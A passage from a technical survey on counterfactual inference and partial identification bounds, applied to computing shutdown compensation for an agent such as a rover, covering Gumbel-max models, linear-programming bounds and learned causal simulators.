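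Oberst and Sontag found the first of these answers odd, because changing from the first action to the second moves the outcome from state 2 to state 3 even though it makes state 3 less likely and leaves state 2 just as likely. They proposed the Gumbel-max model, which rules such cases out. Their intuition is reasonable, but it is about mechanisms, and the transition probabilities can't confirm it.

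The number of compatible models grows quickly with the length of a run. If each step allows just two orderings, ten steps allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, all with the same transition probabilities. The ambiguity disappears if each action has a fixed result in each state, as in the grid world that Buesing and colleagues used.

### Replaying a run from its starting state

When every transition is deterministic, the only thing left to be uncertain about is the state in which the run began. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the starting state in a method they call the policy counterfactual. It is meant for cases where a reward should depend on some event X, but the agent could bring X about for its own benefit. They replace X with a different event Y: that X would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy, π₀, from the start. To find the probability of Y after a history h, they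 infer from h how likely each starting state is, replay the default policy from each, and average the results:

$$P(Y\mid h)=\sum_s P(s_0=s\mid h)\;P(X\mid s_0=s,\ \pi_0)$$

They proved that the agent's choices can't shift the expected value of this probability. In their concert example, X means that a guest has a wristband, and the default policy is to ask everyone for identification. Under that policy adults get wristbands and teenagers don't, so Y amounts to whether the guest is an adult. A robot that gets its bar reward according to Y gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. It never has to follow the default policy, which would score badly because it annoys every guest.

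The same recipe gives a form of trajectory-level compensation with the continuation return in place of X. The payer infers the starting state from the whole run, including the record after the press, then replays the run from that state without a press and pays the average return. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the policy counterfactual depends on which model of the environment is used, but that some other models, equivalent from the agent's point of view, would also work. These models would all protect the agent's incentives, but they can give different payments after the same run.

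*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence between partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which model environments that an agent sees only in part. Two environments are equivalent if a single agent could never tell which one it was in, whatever it did. They are counterfactually equivalent if even several agents that share the same chance events could never tell by comparing their observations.

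Armstrong's example has two actions, each of which leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Suppose the actions are continuing, which returns 10 or 2, and shutting down, which gives a high or low reading. The table applies the replay to four versions of this environment. The agent can't tell the starting states apart in any of them.

| What the starting state determines | Replayed return after a shutdown and a high reading | Replayed return after continuing and earning 10 |
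|---|---|---|
| Nothing (μ) | 6 | 6 |
| The return only (μ′) | 6 | 10 |
| The return and the reading, independently (μ*) | 6 | 10 |
| The return and the reading, which move together (μ″) | 10 | 10 |

A single agent takes one of two actions and sees one of two equally likely outcomes. So it can't tell whether the outcome was randomly determined before the run began or during it, or whether the outcomes of the two actions are correlated.

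Several agents that experienced the same chance events could detect the second difference, but still not the first. In μ, μ′ and μ*, one agent continues and earns 10 while another shuts down and gets a low reading a quarter of the time, but in μ″ this never happens. To make this comparison, operators would need a twin of the stopped rover that met exactly the same chance events, including the same dust, and they don't have one.

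The last column of the table shows a flaw in the replay. In μ, a rover that continued and earned 10 is assigned 6 as the amount it would have earned by continuing. This happens because the replay redraws any chance event that the starting state doesn't determine, even if the run has already settled it. Armstrong's main theorem offers a fix. For any finite number of turns, every environment has a counterfactually equivalent version with all of its uncertainty in the starting state. Armstrong also proved that such versions are interchangeable for describing what an agent can learn, so they give the same replays. A designer who converts the environment to such a version before the replay will get 10 in the last column.

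But the conversion doesn't determine how the results of different actions are paired. Armstrong defines shared luck in an ordinary environment by drawing those results independently, and the converted version keeps that independence. Starting from μ, it produces μ* and a payment of 6 after a high reading, never μ″ and a payment of 10. The independence comes from the definition rather than from anything the rover did, though it may be a sensible default.

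### Simulators that take noise as an input

Even a simulator that fits the data well doesn't settle the counterfactual. A common kind is a neural network that turns a situation, an action and some random numbers into an outcome. An engineer can hold the random numbers fixed, switch the button from pressed to not pressed, and read off the predicted earnings for the same run. This is the correct procedure for a structural causal model. But training only fits the network to the distribution of outcomes in each branch, so the way the random numbers pair outcomes across branches need not match the world.

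Suppose a simulated rover draws one random number u between 0 and 1. Without a press, it earns 10 if u is above 1/2 and 2 otherwise. After a press, its meter reads high if u is above 1/2. This simulator fits the data perfectly, and the payment after a high reading is 10. If we replace u with 1 − u in the pressed branch only, the simulator fits just as well, but the payment after a high reading is 2. Someone who saw only one of these simulators would get the same payment for a high reading on every run, and might mistake that consistency for evidence that the payment is correct.

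Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models*, constructed a more general version of this problem. In their example, the noise is a pair of independent standard normal numbers, which can be pictured as a random point on a plane. Rotating the plane around its centre leaves the distribution of the point unchanged. A simulator that applies the true function, but rotates the point first whenever the button is pressed, therefore fits unlimited data as well as the truth does. It gives different counterfactuals unless the direction of the point makes no difference. They also proved that the ambiguity disappears for a continuous outcome if the noise is a single number and more of it always raises the outcome, but an engineer has to assume this rather than learn it from the data.

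More recent methods also rely on assumptions that tie the branches together. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that even a perfect model of observed transitions does not determine the pairing. Its method then assumes that, to a first approximation, changing the action shifts the outcome by the same amount in every run. On this assumption, a current that carried a boat three metres east of its predicted position would also have carried it three metres east of the position predicted for a different heading. This is plausible for boats but hard to apply to the rover, because a charge reading and a survey return are different quantities, not shifted versions of each other.

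*Look Back* (2026) shows that a world model can give exact counterfactuals without any paired data, even if it has the wrong noise distribution, as long as one can recover the noise from the outcome it produced. This does not contradict the argument above, because the result also requires the mapping between the model's noise and the real noise to be the same for every state and action. The rotation above violates this condition because it applies only when the button is pressed, and one cannot tell from the data whether a simulator contains such a rotation.

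*Deep Counterfactual Estimation with Categorical Background Variables* (De Brouwer, 2022) assumes that the main hidden causes fall into a few distinct groups, such as the stages of a disease. Patients at any one dose then form recognisable clusters, but the data don't show which cluster at one dose corresponds to which at another. The paper's proof matches the clusters by following them as the dose changes continuously. A shutdown button is either pressed or not, so there are no intermediate values through which to follow the clusters.

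Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman suggest testing a trained network by training a second one to fit the data equally well while disagreeing with the first about counterfactuals as much as possible. In a case with a provably unique answer, the second network's fit began to worsen as soon as the two disagreed. In a case with two-dimensional noise, the second network kept fitting well until the average squared disagreement reached about 1. On that scale, assuming that the intervention changed nothing would also give an error of about 1, so the first network's counterfactuals might have been no more accurate than that assumption.

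For shutdown compensation, an engineer could train the second simulator to make the payment as high or as low as possible while still fitting the data. A wide gap between the two simulators' payments would show that the first simulator's figure depends on an arbitrary pairing. A narrow gap would be less conclusive, because training might have failed to find the most extreme model that fits the data.

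## Bounds for a single observed outcome

When returns and readings take only a few values, Balke and Pearl's method calculates the bounds exactly, without training a second simulator to search for extreme models. The method replaces the noise with a short list of the ways the noise could affect these values, then finds the probabilities over that list that make the answer as small or as large as possible.

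### From noise to response functions

Bob's four dispositions (go regardless, stay home regardless, copy Ann or do the opposite) are response functions, rules that give his action for each action Ann might take. Illness, deadlines and his mood affect what he does only by determining which rule he follows, so a single variable with four values can replace all the noise.

Tonight both stayed home, which fits only the rules "copy" and "stay home regardless". Bob would have come with Ann only if his rule was "copy", so the counterfactual probability is the probability of "copy" divided by the combined probability of those two rules. The records show that this combined probability is 90%. They are also consistent with any probability from 0 to 10% for "go regardless". Since "copy" and "go regardless" add up to 90%, "copy" has a probability between 80% and 90%. Dividing by 90% gives a range from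 8/9 to 1. The illness and anger explanations give the two ends of this range, about 89% and 100%.

For the rover, the noise matters only through the return it would produce without a press and the reading it would produce after one. Write r with two subscripts for the probability of each combination, so that r₁₀,H is the probability of a return of 10 and a high reading. The payment after a high reading is

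$$C_{\text{traj}}(h,\text{high}) = \frac{10\,r_{10,H} + 2\,r_{2,H}}{1/2}$$

and the known distributions require that

$$\begin{aligned}
r_{10,H}+r_{10,L} &= \tfrac12, & r_{2,H}+r_{2,L} &= \tfrac12,\\
r_{10,H}+r_{2,H} &= \tfrac12, & r_{10,L}+r_{2,L} &= \tfrac12,
\end{aligned}$$

with no probability below zero. The payment and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns, which makes this a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves exactly. Here it is easy to solve by hand. Let p again be r₁₀,H, which can take any value from 0 to 1/2. The payment is then 2 + 16p after a high reading and 10 − 16p after a low one, so it can be anything from 2 to 10 in either case. These are sharp bounds, because some compatible model attains each end.

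The range is as wide as possible, since no rover earns less than 2 or more than 10. The data still imply that the two payments add up to 12 for any value of p, so a payer who gives 10 after a high reading must give 2 after a low one.

The bounds are narrower for a more common reading. Suppose the meter reads high after only a quarter of presses. A high reading still allows any payment from 2 to 10, but a low one allows only 4.67 to 7.33. Three quarters of runs now have low readings, but only half of all runs would have earned 10, so some runs with low readings must be ones that would have earned 2.

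### The range for any distribution of returns

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose a press produces the record m with probability q, given the history h, and assume as before that the press is independent of the noise. In a compatible model, let s(g) be the share of runs with a continuation return of g that would produce m after a press. The model must satisfy

$$0 \le s(g) \le 1, \qquad E[s(G)\mid h] = q$$

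and the payment is

$$C_{\text{traj}}(h,m) = \frac{E[G\,s(G)\mid h]}{q}$$

Any function s that meets these conditions belongs to some compatible model. We can build such a model by attaching the record m to a share s(g) of the runs at each return g, then spreading the other records over the remaining runs in their known proportions.

To make the payment as large as possible, the record should go to the runs with the highest returns. If it covered some run while leaving out another with a higher return, swapping the two would raise the payment and leave q unchanged. At the maximum, therefore, the record covers every run above some cut-off and none below it, along with whatever share of runs at the cut-off brings the total to q. The minimum works the same way from the bottom. Let Q(t) be the return that separates the lowest fraction t of runs from the rest. Then

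$$\frac1q\int_0^q Q(t)\,dt \;\le\; C_{\text{traj}}(h,m) \;\le\; \frac1q\int_{1-q}^1 Q(t)\,dt$$

The payment lies between the mean of the lowest q-fraction of returns and the mean of the highest q-fraction. Every value in this range, including both ends, is attainable because mixtures of the two extreme versions of s also meet the conditions. To estimate the bounds for a record that follows 5% of presses, an operator with 1,000 undisturbed runs would average the lowest 50 returns and, separately, the highest 50.

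Suppose returns are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The lowest fraction q of returns then runs from 0 to 10q and has a mean of 5q, while the highest fraction q has a mean of 10 − 5q.

| Probability of the record, q | Lowest payment | Highest payment | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 1/8 | 0.625 | 9.375 | 8.75 |

The first row describes a broken meter that always gives the same reading. The second row describes a meter that reads high or low equally often. The third row describes one combination of readings from three meters of the second kind, if all eight combinations are equally likely.

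A more detailed record therefore widens the bounds. As q shrinks, the mean of the lowest q-fraction falls or stays the same, and the mean of the highest q-fraction rises or stays the same. The ordinary average, which is the value at q = 1, always lies within the bounds and is the correct payment when the record is unrelated to the return.

Adding instruments can widen the bounds because the payer doesn't know how their readings relate to the return, and each instrument adds another relationship that the data don't identify. If the payer knew these relationships, three instruments would predict the return at least as well as one. A complete sensor log may never repeat, so q is close to 0 and the bounds are almost as wide as the full range of possible returns. A designer who wants narrow bounds could base the payment on a coarse summary of the log, chosen in advance. However, that summary may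 omit what the agent privately knew about its prospects, which was the main reason for using the record.

When large returns are rare, the bounds can widen sharply as records become more detailed. Suppose 99 runs in 100 earn 2 and the other earns 402, for an average of 6. If a record appears after half of all presses, the payment can be anywhere from 2 to 10, as in the original example. If it appears after only 1% of presses, the range is 2 to 402.

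A payer who knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns can still limit the payment. The covariance between the return and the appearance of the record is q times the gap between the payment and μ. It can't exceed the product of their standard deviations, which is σ√(q(1 − q)). Hence

$$|C_{\text{traj}}(h,m) - \mu| \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

The rover's returns have a standard deviation of 4, so with q = 1/2 the formula gives 6 ± 4, which is the exact range. For returns spread evenly from 0 to 10, the same q gives about 2.1 to 7.9, slightly wider than the true 2.5 to 7.5. At q = 1/8 the formula gives about −2.6 to 12.6 for these returns, which is useless because it is wider than their full range.

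### What a causal graph can add

The bounds above use only the distribution of returns and the probability of the record. A causal graph, which shows which variables can affect which others, sometimes rules out most of the pairings that remain. In an invented lawsuit from Balke and Pearl, a company posts free samples of an antacid to a randomly chosen tenth of a city's households. A man takes his sample and develops an ulcer, and the question is whether he would have developed one if the company had never sent the sample.

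Of the people who received a sample, 14% took the antacid and developed an ulcer. Of those who didn't receive one, 36% developed an ulcer. With these two figures alone, the chance that the man would have had an ulcer anyway could be anything from 0 to 100%, because all or none of the 14% he belongs to could be among the 36% who would develop an ulcer without a sample.

The graph adds the assumption that a sample can affect ulcers only by changing whether people take the antacid. The data show that 32% of people would neither take it nor develop an ulcer if they received no sample, and that 67% would not take it but would develop an ulcer if they received one. Nobody belongs to both groups, because someone who takes nothing in either case must have the same outcome in both. The groups therefore make up 99% of people. Anyone who would respond to a sample as the man did, and would also have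 had an ulcer without it, is outside both groups, so at most 1% of people can be like that. Since 14% of people would respond to a sample as he did, the chance that he would have had an ulcer without it is at most about 7%. The sample almost certainly caused his ulcer, even though the antacid prevents ulcers on average in the same data.

Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, extended the method to any causal graph without cycles whose observed variables take finitely many values. They proved that hidden causes of any kind, including continuous ones, can be replaced by hidden causes with finitely many states without changing any counterfactual the graph allows. They call the resulting models canonical. The number of states a hidden cause needs is the product of the numbers of possible response functions for the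 observed variables connected to it, either directly or through a chain of shared hidden causes. In one of their examples, Z affects X, X affects Y, all three are binary, and hidden causes link them all. Z has 2 possible response functions and X and Y have 4 each, so each hidden cause needs 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 states.

A yes-or-no variable has 4 response functions with one yes-or-no cause, 16 with two, 256 with three, and 65,536 with four. The rover's single press is much easier to analyze because the button has only two settings. With 100 possible returns and 100 possible readings, there are only 10,000 combinations.

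Independent hidden causes make the bounds harder to compute. Suppose a press changes the battery's charge, and the charge together with some independent luck determines whether the radio works. Whether a radio that failed after a press would have worked without one depends on the response functions of both the battery and the radio. The program has to multiply their unknown probabilities, so it is polynomial rather than linear. Zhang and colleagues proved that its solution gives sharp bounds, but finding it can take exponential time. Balke and Pearl had already warned that a solver may stop at a local optimum. The reported maximum is then too low or the minimum too high, so the payer believes the range is narrower than it is.

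As a faster alternative, Zhang and colleagues draw many models at random, favouring those that fit the data, and report the range of values these models give. In a test with 1,000 observations of two yes-or-no variables, the method reproduced a known sharp range of 0 to 0.68. In another test, with three ten-valued variables and a mix of observational and experimental data, it gave a range of 0.49 to 0.85 for a true value of 0.64. They knew of no other method that could handle that case.

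Two papers from 2026 identify problems that stay linear. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) considers graphs in which each group of variables linked by hidden causes has at most two such causes. It gives exact conditions, checkable on the graph, under which a single linear program produces the sharp bounds. In one example, assuming that two hidden causes are independent, rather than possibly related, lowers the upper bound on the probability that an early variable makes the difference to a later one from 0.65 to 0.60.

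Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, compute bounds without a causal graph. They assume only that causes come before effects, in an order implied by the question, and this always gives a linear program. Grouping unknowns that behave alike makes the program smaller. For a question about gender and university admissions, it reduced 294,912 unknowns to 60. The bounds are wider than they would be with a graph. In data from a heart disease trial, the bounds on one effect of treatment were −0.60 to 0.69 without a graph and −0.20 to 0.39 with one.

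In the admissions data, Rossetto and Antonucci also found that bounding a quantity directly gave a much narrower range than bounding its parts and combining them. The same is true of shutdown payments. Suppose returns of 0, 5 and 10 are equally likely and a record follows half of all presses. Each return can then account for at most two thirds of the runs with that record, so the maximum payment is 10 × 2/3 + 5 × 1/3, or about 8.33. Bounding the shares of 5s and 10s separately gives a maximum of 10, which is too high because both shares can't be two thirds at once.

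### Hard problems and limited data

Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023) proved in *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* that computing these bounds is NP-hard even when the graph has at most one path between any two variables. No algorithm can therefore handle every large graph efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This result concerns graphs with many variables, whereas the bounds for a single press with no further assumptions require only sorting and averaging.

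For larger problems, Zaffalon and colleagues start from random guesses about the hidden causes and adjust each one until it fits the data. Each successful run produces one compatible model, and the range of answers widens with more runs. In tests on 101 simulated models, fewer than 200 runs were enough in most cases to bring the typical error below a tenth of the true width. The range can never be too wide, because every answer comes from a compatible model, but it can be too narrow. A payer who wants to guard against the worst case should therefore add a margin.

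They also applied the method to data simulated from an earlier study of where cancer patients die. They estimated the probability that home assistance makes the difference between dying at home and dying in hospital at 0.30 to 0.31. The range for making patients aware that they were dying was 0.03 to 0.10. These results show that the data and the graph alone can sometimes nearly determine a counterfactual probability.

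Zaffalon and colleagues warn against relying on such bounds without knowing the structural equations, the functions that produce each variable from its causes. The usual programs keep only models that match the observed frequencies exactly. But a finite sample rarely matches the process that produced it, so the programs may discard the true model. In their example, records of 700 patients imply that treatment makes the difference to recovery for at most 1.5% of people. They then construct a model with fewer possible mechanisms. It can't match those records exactly, and the true figure in it is 15%.

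This model is very unlikely to have produced the records, although Zaffalon and colleagues consider it quite plausible that it could have. It gives treated women a 47% chance of recovery, but only 1 of the 110 treated women in the data recovered. Under this model, the chance of so few recoveries is less than 10⁻²⁸. Zaffalon and colleagues acknowledge that the problem disappears with unlimited data, and they leave open how serious it is in practice.

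Smaller errors of this kind are still likely. Suppose the rover's high readings always coincide with returns of 10, and the true probability of both is 1/2. By chance, 48% of the undisturbed runs in the sample earn 10 and 52% of the stopped runs give high readings. The calculated maximum payment after a high reading is (10 × 0.48 + 2 × 0.04)/0.52, or about 9.38, so the bounds exclude the correct payment of 10. The payer can avoid this by calculating the bounds for every pair of frequencies within the margin of error and taking the widest range.

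### Neural networks that estimate bounds

All of these methods solve a new problem for each dataset and question. Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, instead train one neural network to estimate the bounds. They generate canonical models with random graphs and random hidden causes, draw a dataset from each, and calculate the true answer to a counterfactual question. The network learns to predict the answer from the dataset. Because many models with different answers produce similar data, the network predicts a distribution of answers, whose ends serve as the bounds. Bellot and Dhir proved that these ends converge to the sharp bounds as the dataset grows, if the network is flexible enough and the training succeeds.

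They compared the network with the random sampling method of Zhang and colleagues. Coverage in the table is the share of tests in which the estimated range was wide enough. The three-variable tests used a known graph and ranges meant to have 95% coverage.

| Test | Method | Coverage | Average width | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, 10 observations | Network | 0.99 | 0.70 | 4 |
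| | Sampling | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1,053 |
| Two variables, 400 observations | Network | 1.00 | 0.63 | 25 |
| | Sampling | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1,521 |
| Three variables, 10 observations | Network | 0.90 | 0.55 | 2 |
| | Sampling | 1.00 | 0.85 | 823 |
| Three variables, 400 observations | Network | 0.985 | 0.47 | 18 |
| | Sampling | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1,062 |

In these tests, the network is more than 50 times faster and its ranges are usually narrower, but with very little data they are sometimes too narrow. Each variable had only two possible values, and exact formulas already exist for problems this small, so the results don't yet show that a network can handle the large graphs for which exact methods are too slow. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) describes a similar network that takes a limit on the strength of hidden causes as an input, and *IV-ICL* (2026)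 applies the approach to experiments in which people may ignore their assigned treatment.

Bellot and Dhir show that, as the data grow, the shape of the network's distribution between its two ends comes to depend only on how often each kind of model appeared in training. A network trained on a different mixture of "together" and "opposite" models would give the same bounds from the same data but a different average, so the average is a poor choice of payment.

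## Assumptions that narrow the range

The data alone allow the rover's payment after a high reading to be anything from 2 to 10. To narrow this range, the payer has to assume something about how the same chance events would affect both branches.

### Ordered responses

One natural assumption is that if one run would earn a higher return than another without a press, it never gives a lower reading after a press. Dust on the panels, for example, would lower both the return and the reading. The assumption would fail if strong sun were good for survey work but made the meter overheat and read low.

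In the original example, high readings and returns of 10 are equally common, so only the "together" model remains. The payments are 10 after a high reading and 2 after a low one. If the meter reads high after only a quarter of presses, the payment is still 10 after a high reading but rises to about 4.67 after a low one.

The ordering assumption always selects an end of the range, giving the highest payment the data allow after the best reading and the lowest after the worst. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) proves a similar result for yes-or-no variables. If no mechanism reverses direction, the probability that an outcome would have happened without its supposed cause takes the largest value the data permit. Because the assumption selects an extreme, it is risky. If the rover's readings and returns actually move in opposite directions,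 every payment is wrong by 8.

A milder assumption is that a high reading is good news, so runs with high readings would have earned at least 6 on average. The payment is then between 6 and 10 after a high reading and between 2 and 6 after a low one.

Medical researchers often assume that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone, which rules out the people they call "defiers". Angry Bob is a defier, and if defiers are ruled out, the chance that Bob would have joined Ann at the party is 8/9. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) describes the equivalent assumption for continuous outcomes, that everyone keeps the same rank under either action.

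### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

Ordering doesn't help when outcomes have no natural order, such as the places where a rover might end up. For these cases Oberst and Sontag proposed counterfactual stability. Suppose an action leads to state i with probability pᵢ, and the alternative leads to it with probability p′ᵢ. If the action did lead to state i, the alternative would have led to a different state j only if

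$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

In other words, the outcome changes only if the alternative favours j over i more than the original action did.

In the earlier four-state example, the probabilities of states 1 to 4 are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 after a press and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 without one. The rover shuts down and ends up in state 2. If a rover that continued would earn 6 from state 2, 10 from state 3 and 2 from state 4, the payment can be anything from 2 to 10 with no assumptions. For state 2, the ratio of the probability without a press to the probability after one is 1. Stability rules out state 3 because its ratio is lower, at 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83. State 4 remains possible because its ratio is 2.5. The rover would therefore have reached state 2 or state 4, so the payment is between 2 and 6.

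To get a single figure, Oberst and Sontag chose one model that satisfies stability, the Gumbel-max model. It gives each possible next state a score, log pⱼ + gⱼ, where gⱼ is random noise from a distribution called the Gumbel. The state with the highest score is the one that occurs. This reproduces the transition probabilities exactly. To find out what would have happened, a computer infers the noise from the observed state and uses it again:

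1. Draw the winning score b, which is −log(−log v) for a random number v between 0 and 1.
2. Give the observed state i the noise that produces this score, gᵢ = b − log pᵢ.
3. Give every other state j noise that keeps its score below b. Using the formula for truncated Gumbel noise in *TACC* (2026), this is gⱼ = −log(pⱼe⁻ᵇ − log vⱼ), with a fresh random number vⱼ for each state.
4. Add the same noise to the log probabilities for the other action, log p′ⱼ, and pick the state with the highest score.
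5. Repeat many times and average the returns.

For a small example, we can find the answer without simulation. The probability that state i wins in both branches is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_k \max\left(p_k/p_i,\; p'_k/p'_i\right)}$$

For state 2, this is 1/(1 + 1 + 1.2 + 2) = 1/5.2. Dividing by 0.25, the probability of shutting down in state 2, gives 10/13. The rover would have reached state 2 with probability 10/13 and state 4 with probability 3/13, so the payment is about 5.08. Under stability alone, the payment could be anything from 2 to 6, so the precise figure comes from the choice of Gumbel noise.

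### Counterfactual monotonicity

The Gumbel-max model can also give odd answers. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) shows this with a three-state example. From state 0, a system moves to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Suppose it starts in state 0 and moves to state 1. Where would it have gone if it had started in state 1?

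Suppose the system had started in state 1 instead of state 0. It would have moved to state 0 with probability 0.4 or state 2 with probability 0.6. Both moves were equally likely from the actual starting point and neither occurred, so the observation gives no reason to shift probability from one to the other. Lally and colleagues argue that the probabilities should therefore stay the same. The Gumbel-max model instead changes them to 0.35 and 0.65. It gives each state a partly random score and selects the highest. Because neither state was selected, the model caps both scores, which makes chance less likely to overturn state 2's advantage. If the move from state 0 stands for shutting down a rover and the move from state 1 for letting it continue, and a continuing rover earns 10 from state 2 and 2 from state 0, this change raises the payment from 6.8 to 7.2.

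To prevent this, Lally and colleagues add an assumption they call counterfactual monotonicity. It says that observing an outcome after one action can't lower that outcome's probability under the other action, and that if an outcome was possible but didn't happen, its probability under the other action can't rise. In the three-state example, this fixes the probabilities at 0.4 and 0.6.

The four-state example is less clear-cut. State 4 could have followed the shutdown but didn't, so the probability that the rover would have reached it by continuing can't exceed the ordinary 1/2. The rover would then have reached state 2 with probability at least 1/2, which raises the minimum compensation from 2 to 4.

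A payer who uses one model for every shutdown can narrow the range further. State 1 can't follow continuing, so the runs that shut down in state 1 would have reached one of the other three states if they had continued. Those three states were all possible but didn't occur, so none can become more likely, and all three must keep their ordinary probabilities. A quarter of these runs would therefore have reached state 2. They make up part of the total that reaches state 2 by continuing, so at most three quarters of the runs that shut down in state 2 would also have reached state 2 if they had continued. This lowers the maximum payment to 5.

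| Assumption | Payment after a shutdown in state 2 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 to 10 |
| Stability | 2 to 6 |
| Stability, with monotonicity for this outcome only | 4 to 6 |
| Stability, with monotonicity for every outcome | 4 to 5 |
| Gumbel-max model | 5.08 |

Average compensation in this example is 5. The Gumbel-max figure falls just outside the narrowest range, so it violates monotonicity here too. Lally and colleagues let users drop either assumption if an expert thinks it doesn't fit. In their tests, the two assumptions together narrowed the ranges only modestly.

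### When the branches share no states

Stability and monotonicity compare the probability of the same state under two actions, so they have no effect when no state can follow both actions. This is usually the case with shutdown. After a press, the rover is off, with either a high or a low reading. Without a press, it is working and on course for either 10 or 2. Neither assumption excludes any pairing of these states, so the payment after a high reading can still be anything from 2 to 10.

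The Gumbel-max model nevertheless gives a single answer. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that when the two actions share no possible next states, the model returns the ordinary distribution for the other action. In the third step of the procedure, pⱼ is 0 for a working state because that state can't follow a press, so the formula becomes −log(−log vⱼ), an ordinary draw of noise. The observed state gets unusual noise, but it can't occur in the working branch. The rover therefore gets 6 after either reading.

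The model would give 6 for any meter, including a perfect one. The choice of meter also makes no difference at any later step, because a stopped rover and a working one never share a state. A designer who ran this procedure might therefore wrongly infer that the meter carries no information about returns.

Kazemi and colleagues deal with the problem by considering only alternative paths that stay within reach of the observed one, or return to it within a set number of steps. They designed this method for questions such as how a patient's treatment could have gone better. For shutdown, a short limit would usually exclude continued operation, which is the alternative the payer has to price.

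The ordinary average is sometimes the right answer. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that to find out what a language model would have answered to a different prompt, one should run it on that prompt. The intended design treats each choice of word as pure chance, so the original answer gives no information about the other one. Beckers sees stability as a bias towards similar outcomes that suits only some purposes. If the rover's only uncertainty came from fresh chance after the press, the same reasoning would support paying 6. But some chance factors, such as dust already on the rover's panels, exist before the press and would affect both branches.

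### Describing the state by its parts

Whether the branches share states depends partly on how the designer defines the states. Suppose that, whether or not anyone presses the button, the weather afterwards is clear or cloudy with equal probability. A working rover earns 10 in clear weather and 2 in cloudy weather. The designer could list four states: off and clear, off and cloudy, working and clear, working and cloudy. A press leads only to "off" states and continuing leads only to "working" states, so the branches share no states, and compensation under the Gumbel-max model is 6 even if the weather after shutdown is clear.

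Now suppose the designer treats power and weather as separate variables, each with its own noise. The press doesn't change the probability of either kind of weather, so both have a ratio of 1. Stability allows a change only if the other kind of weather has a higher ratio, so the weather would have been the same without the press. The payment is then 10 in clear weather and 2 in cloudy weather.

Both descriptions give the same transition probabilities. The second also assumes that the weather has its own noise, which acts the same way whether the rover is on or off. This assumption is safe because pressing a button doesn't affect the weather.

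Separating the variables also helps when the press has a small effect. Suppose driving stirs up dust, so the panels end up clean in 60% of stopped runs but only 50% of continuing ones. A continuing rover earns 10 with clean panels and 2 with dusty ones. If a stopped rover has clean panels, the data alone allow any payment from 3.33 to 8.67. Under stability, any rover whose panels would be clean after driving would also have clean panels after stopping. Five sixths of the stopped rovers with clean panels would then have had clean panels after driving too, so the payment is 8.67. A stopped rover with dusty panels gets 2, because its panels would also have been dusty after driving.

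Stability is harder to defend here than for weather. It implies that an action with no effect on the overall probabilities has no effect on any individual run. But a press might fold the panels and shake dust off half the rovers and onto the rest. The proportion of clean panels would stay the same even though every rover's panels changed.

A working rover has no counterpart to the charge reading, so separating the variables doesn't directly connect the reading to the return. The payer has to trace the reading back to factors both branches share, such as weather, dust and battery condition.

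### Invertible mechanisms

Another possible assumption is that the mechanism is invertible, meaning that once its causes are fixed, each value of the noise produces a different outcome. An engineer could then work out the noise from the reading and use it to calculate the return.

For the original rover, invertibility leaves exactly two models. The meter has two possible readings, so the noise can have only two values, and the return either moves with the reading or against it. The payment after a high reading is therefore either 10 or 2. Invertibility rules out every value in between but leaves the bounds unchanged.

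Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, give a condition for two models to imply the same counterfactuals. A single translation of one model's noise into the other's must work for every setting of the causes. They call models that meet this condition exogenously isomorphic. The "together" and "opposite" models fail it because their noise matches if nobody presses the button but has to be swapped if somebody does.

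Chen and Du then prove that the condition always holds for mechanisms in which each variable moves in one direction as its own noise increases, whatever the values of its causes. If a variable has several components, each may also depend on the ones before it. Given the order of causes, independent noise and a suitable continuous distribution, the data determine every counterfactual.

Suppose the rover's returns are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and a single noise variable determines both return and reading. If both rise with the noise, a reading at the 70th percentile implies a return at the 70th percentile, or 7. If they move in opposite directions, the return is 3. For two different quantities such as charge and survey work, fixing the direction is the same as assuming ordered responses. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) drops the fixed direction but needs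 an additional form of invariance.

*CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the stricter assumption that each variable equals a function of its causes plus independent noise. If every variable is recorded, the data and the causal graph then determine what would have happened in an individual case. But different graphs can fit the same data and give different answers, so *CAFE* trains a network to weight each answer by how plausible its graph is. A payer who used the weighted average would be relying partly on assumptions built into the training about which graphs are plausible.

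### Limits on curvature

Invertibility usually requires a single source of noise for each outcome. In *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model*, Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) call this unrealistic because an illness such as cancer has many hidden causes. They proved that with two or more sources of noise, an exact continuous observation doesn't narrow the range at all, even if every function is smooth. This matches the earlier result for very detailed records.

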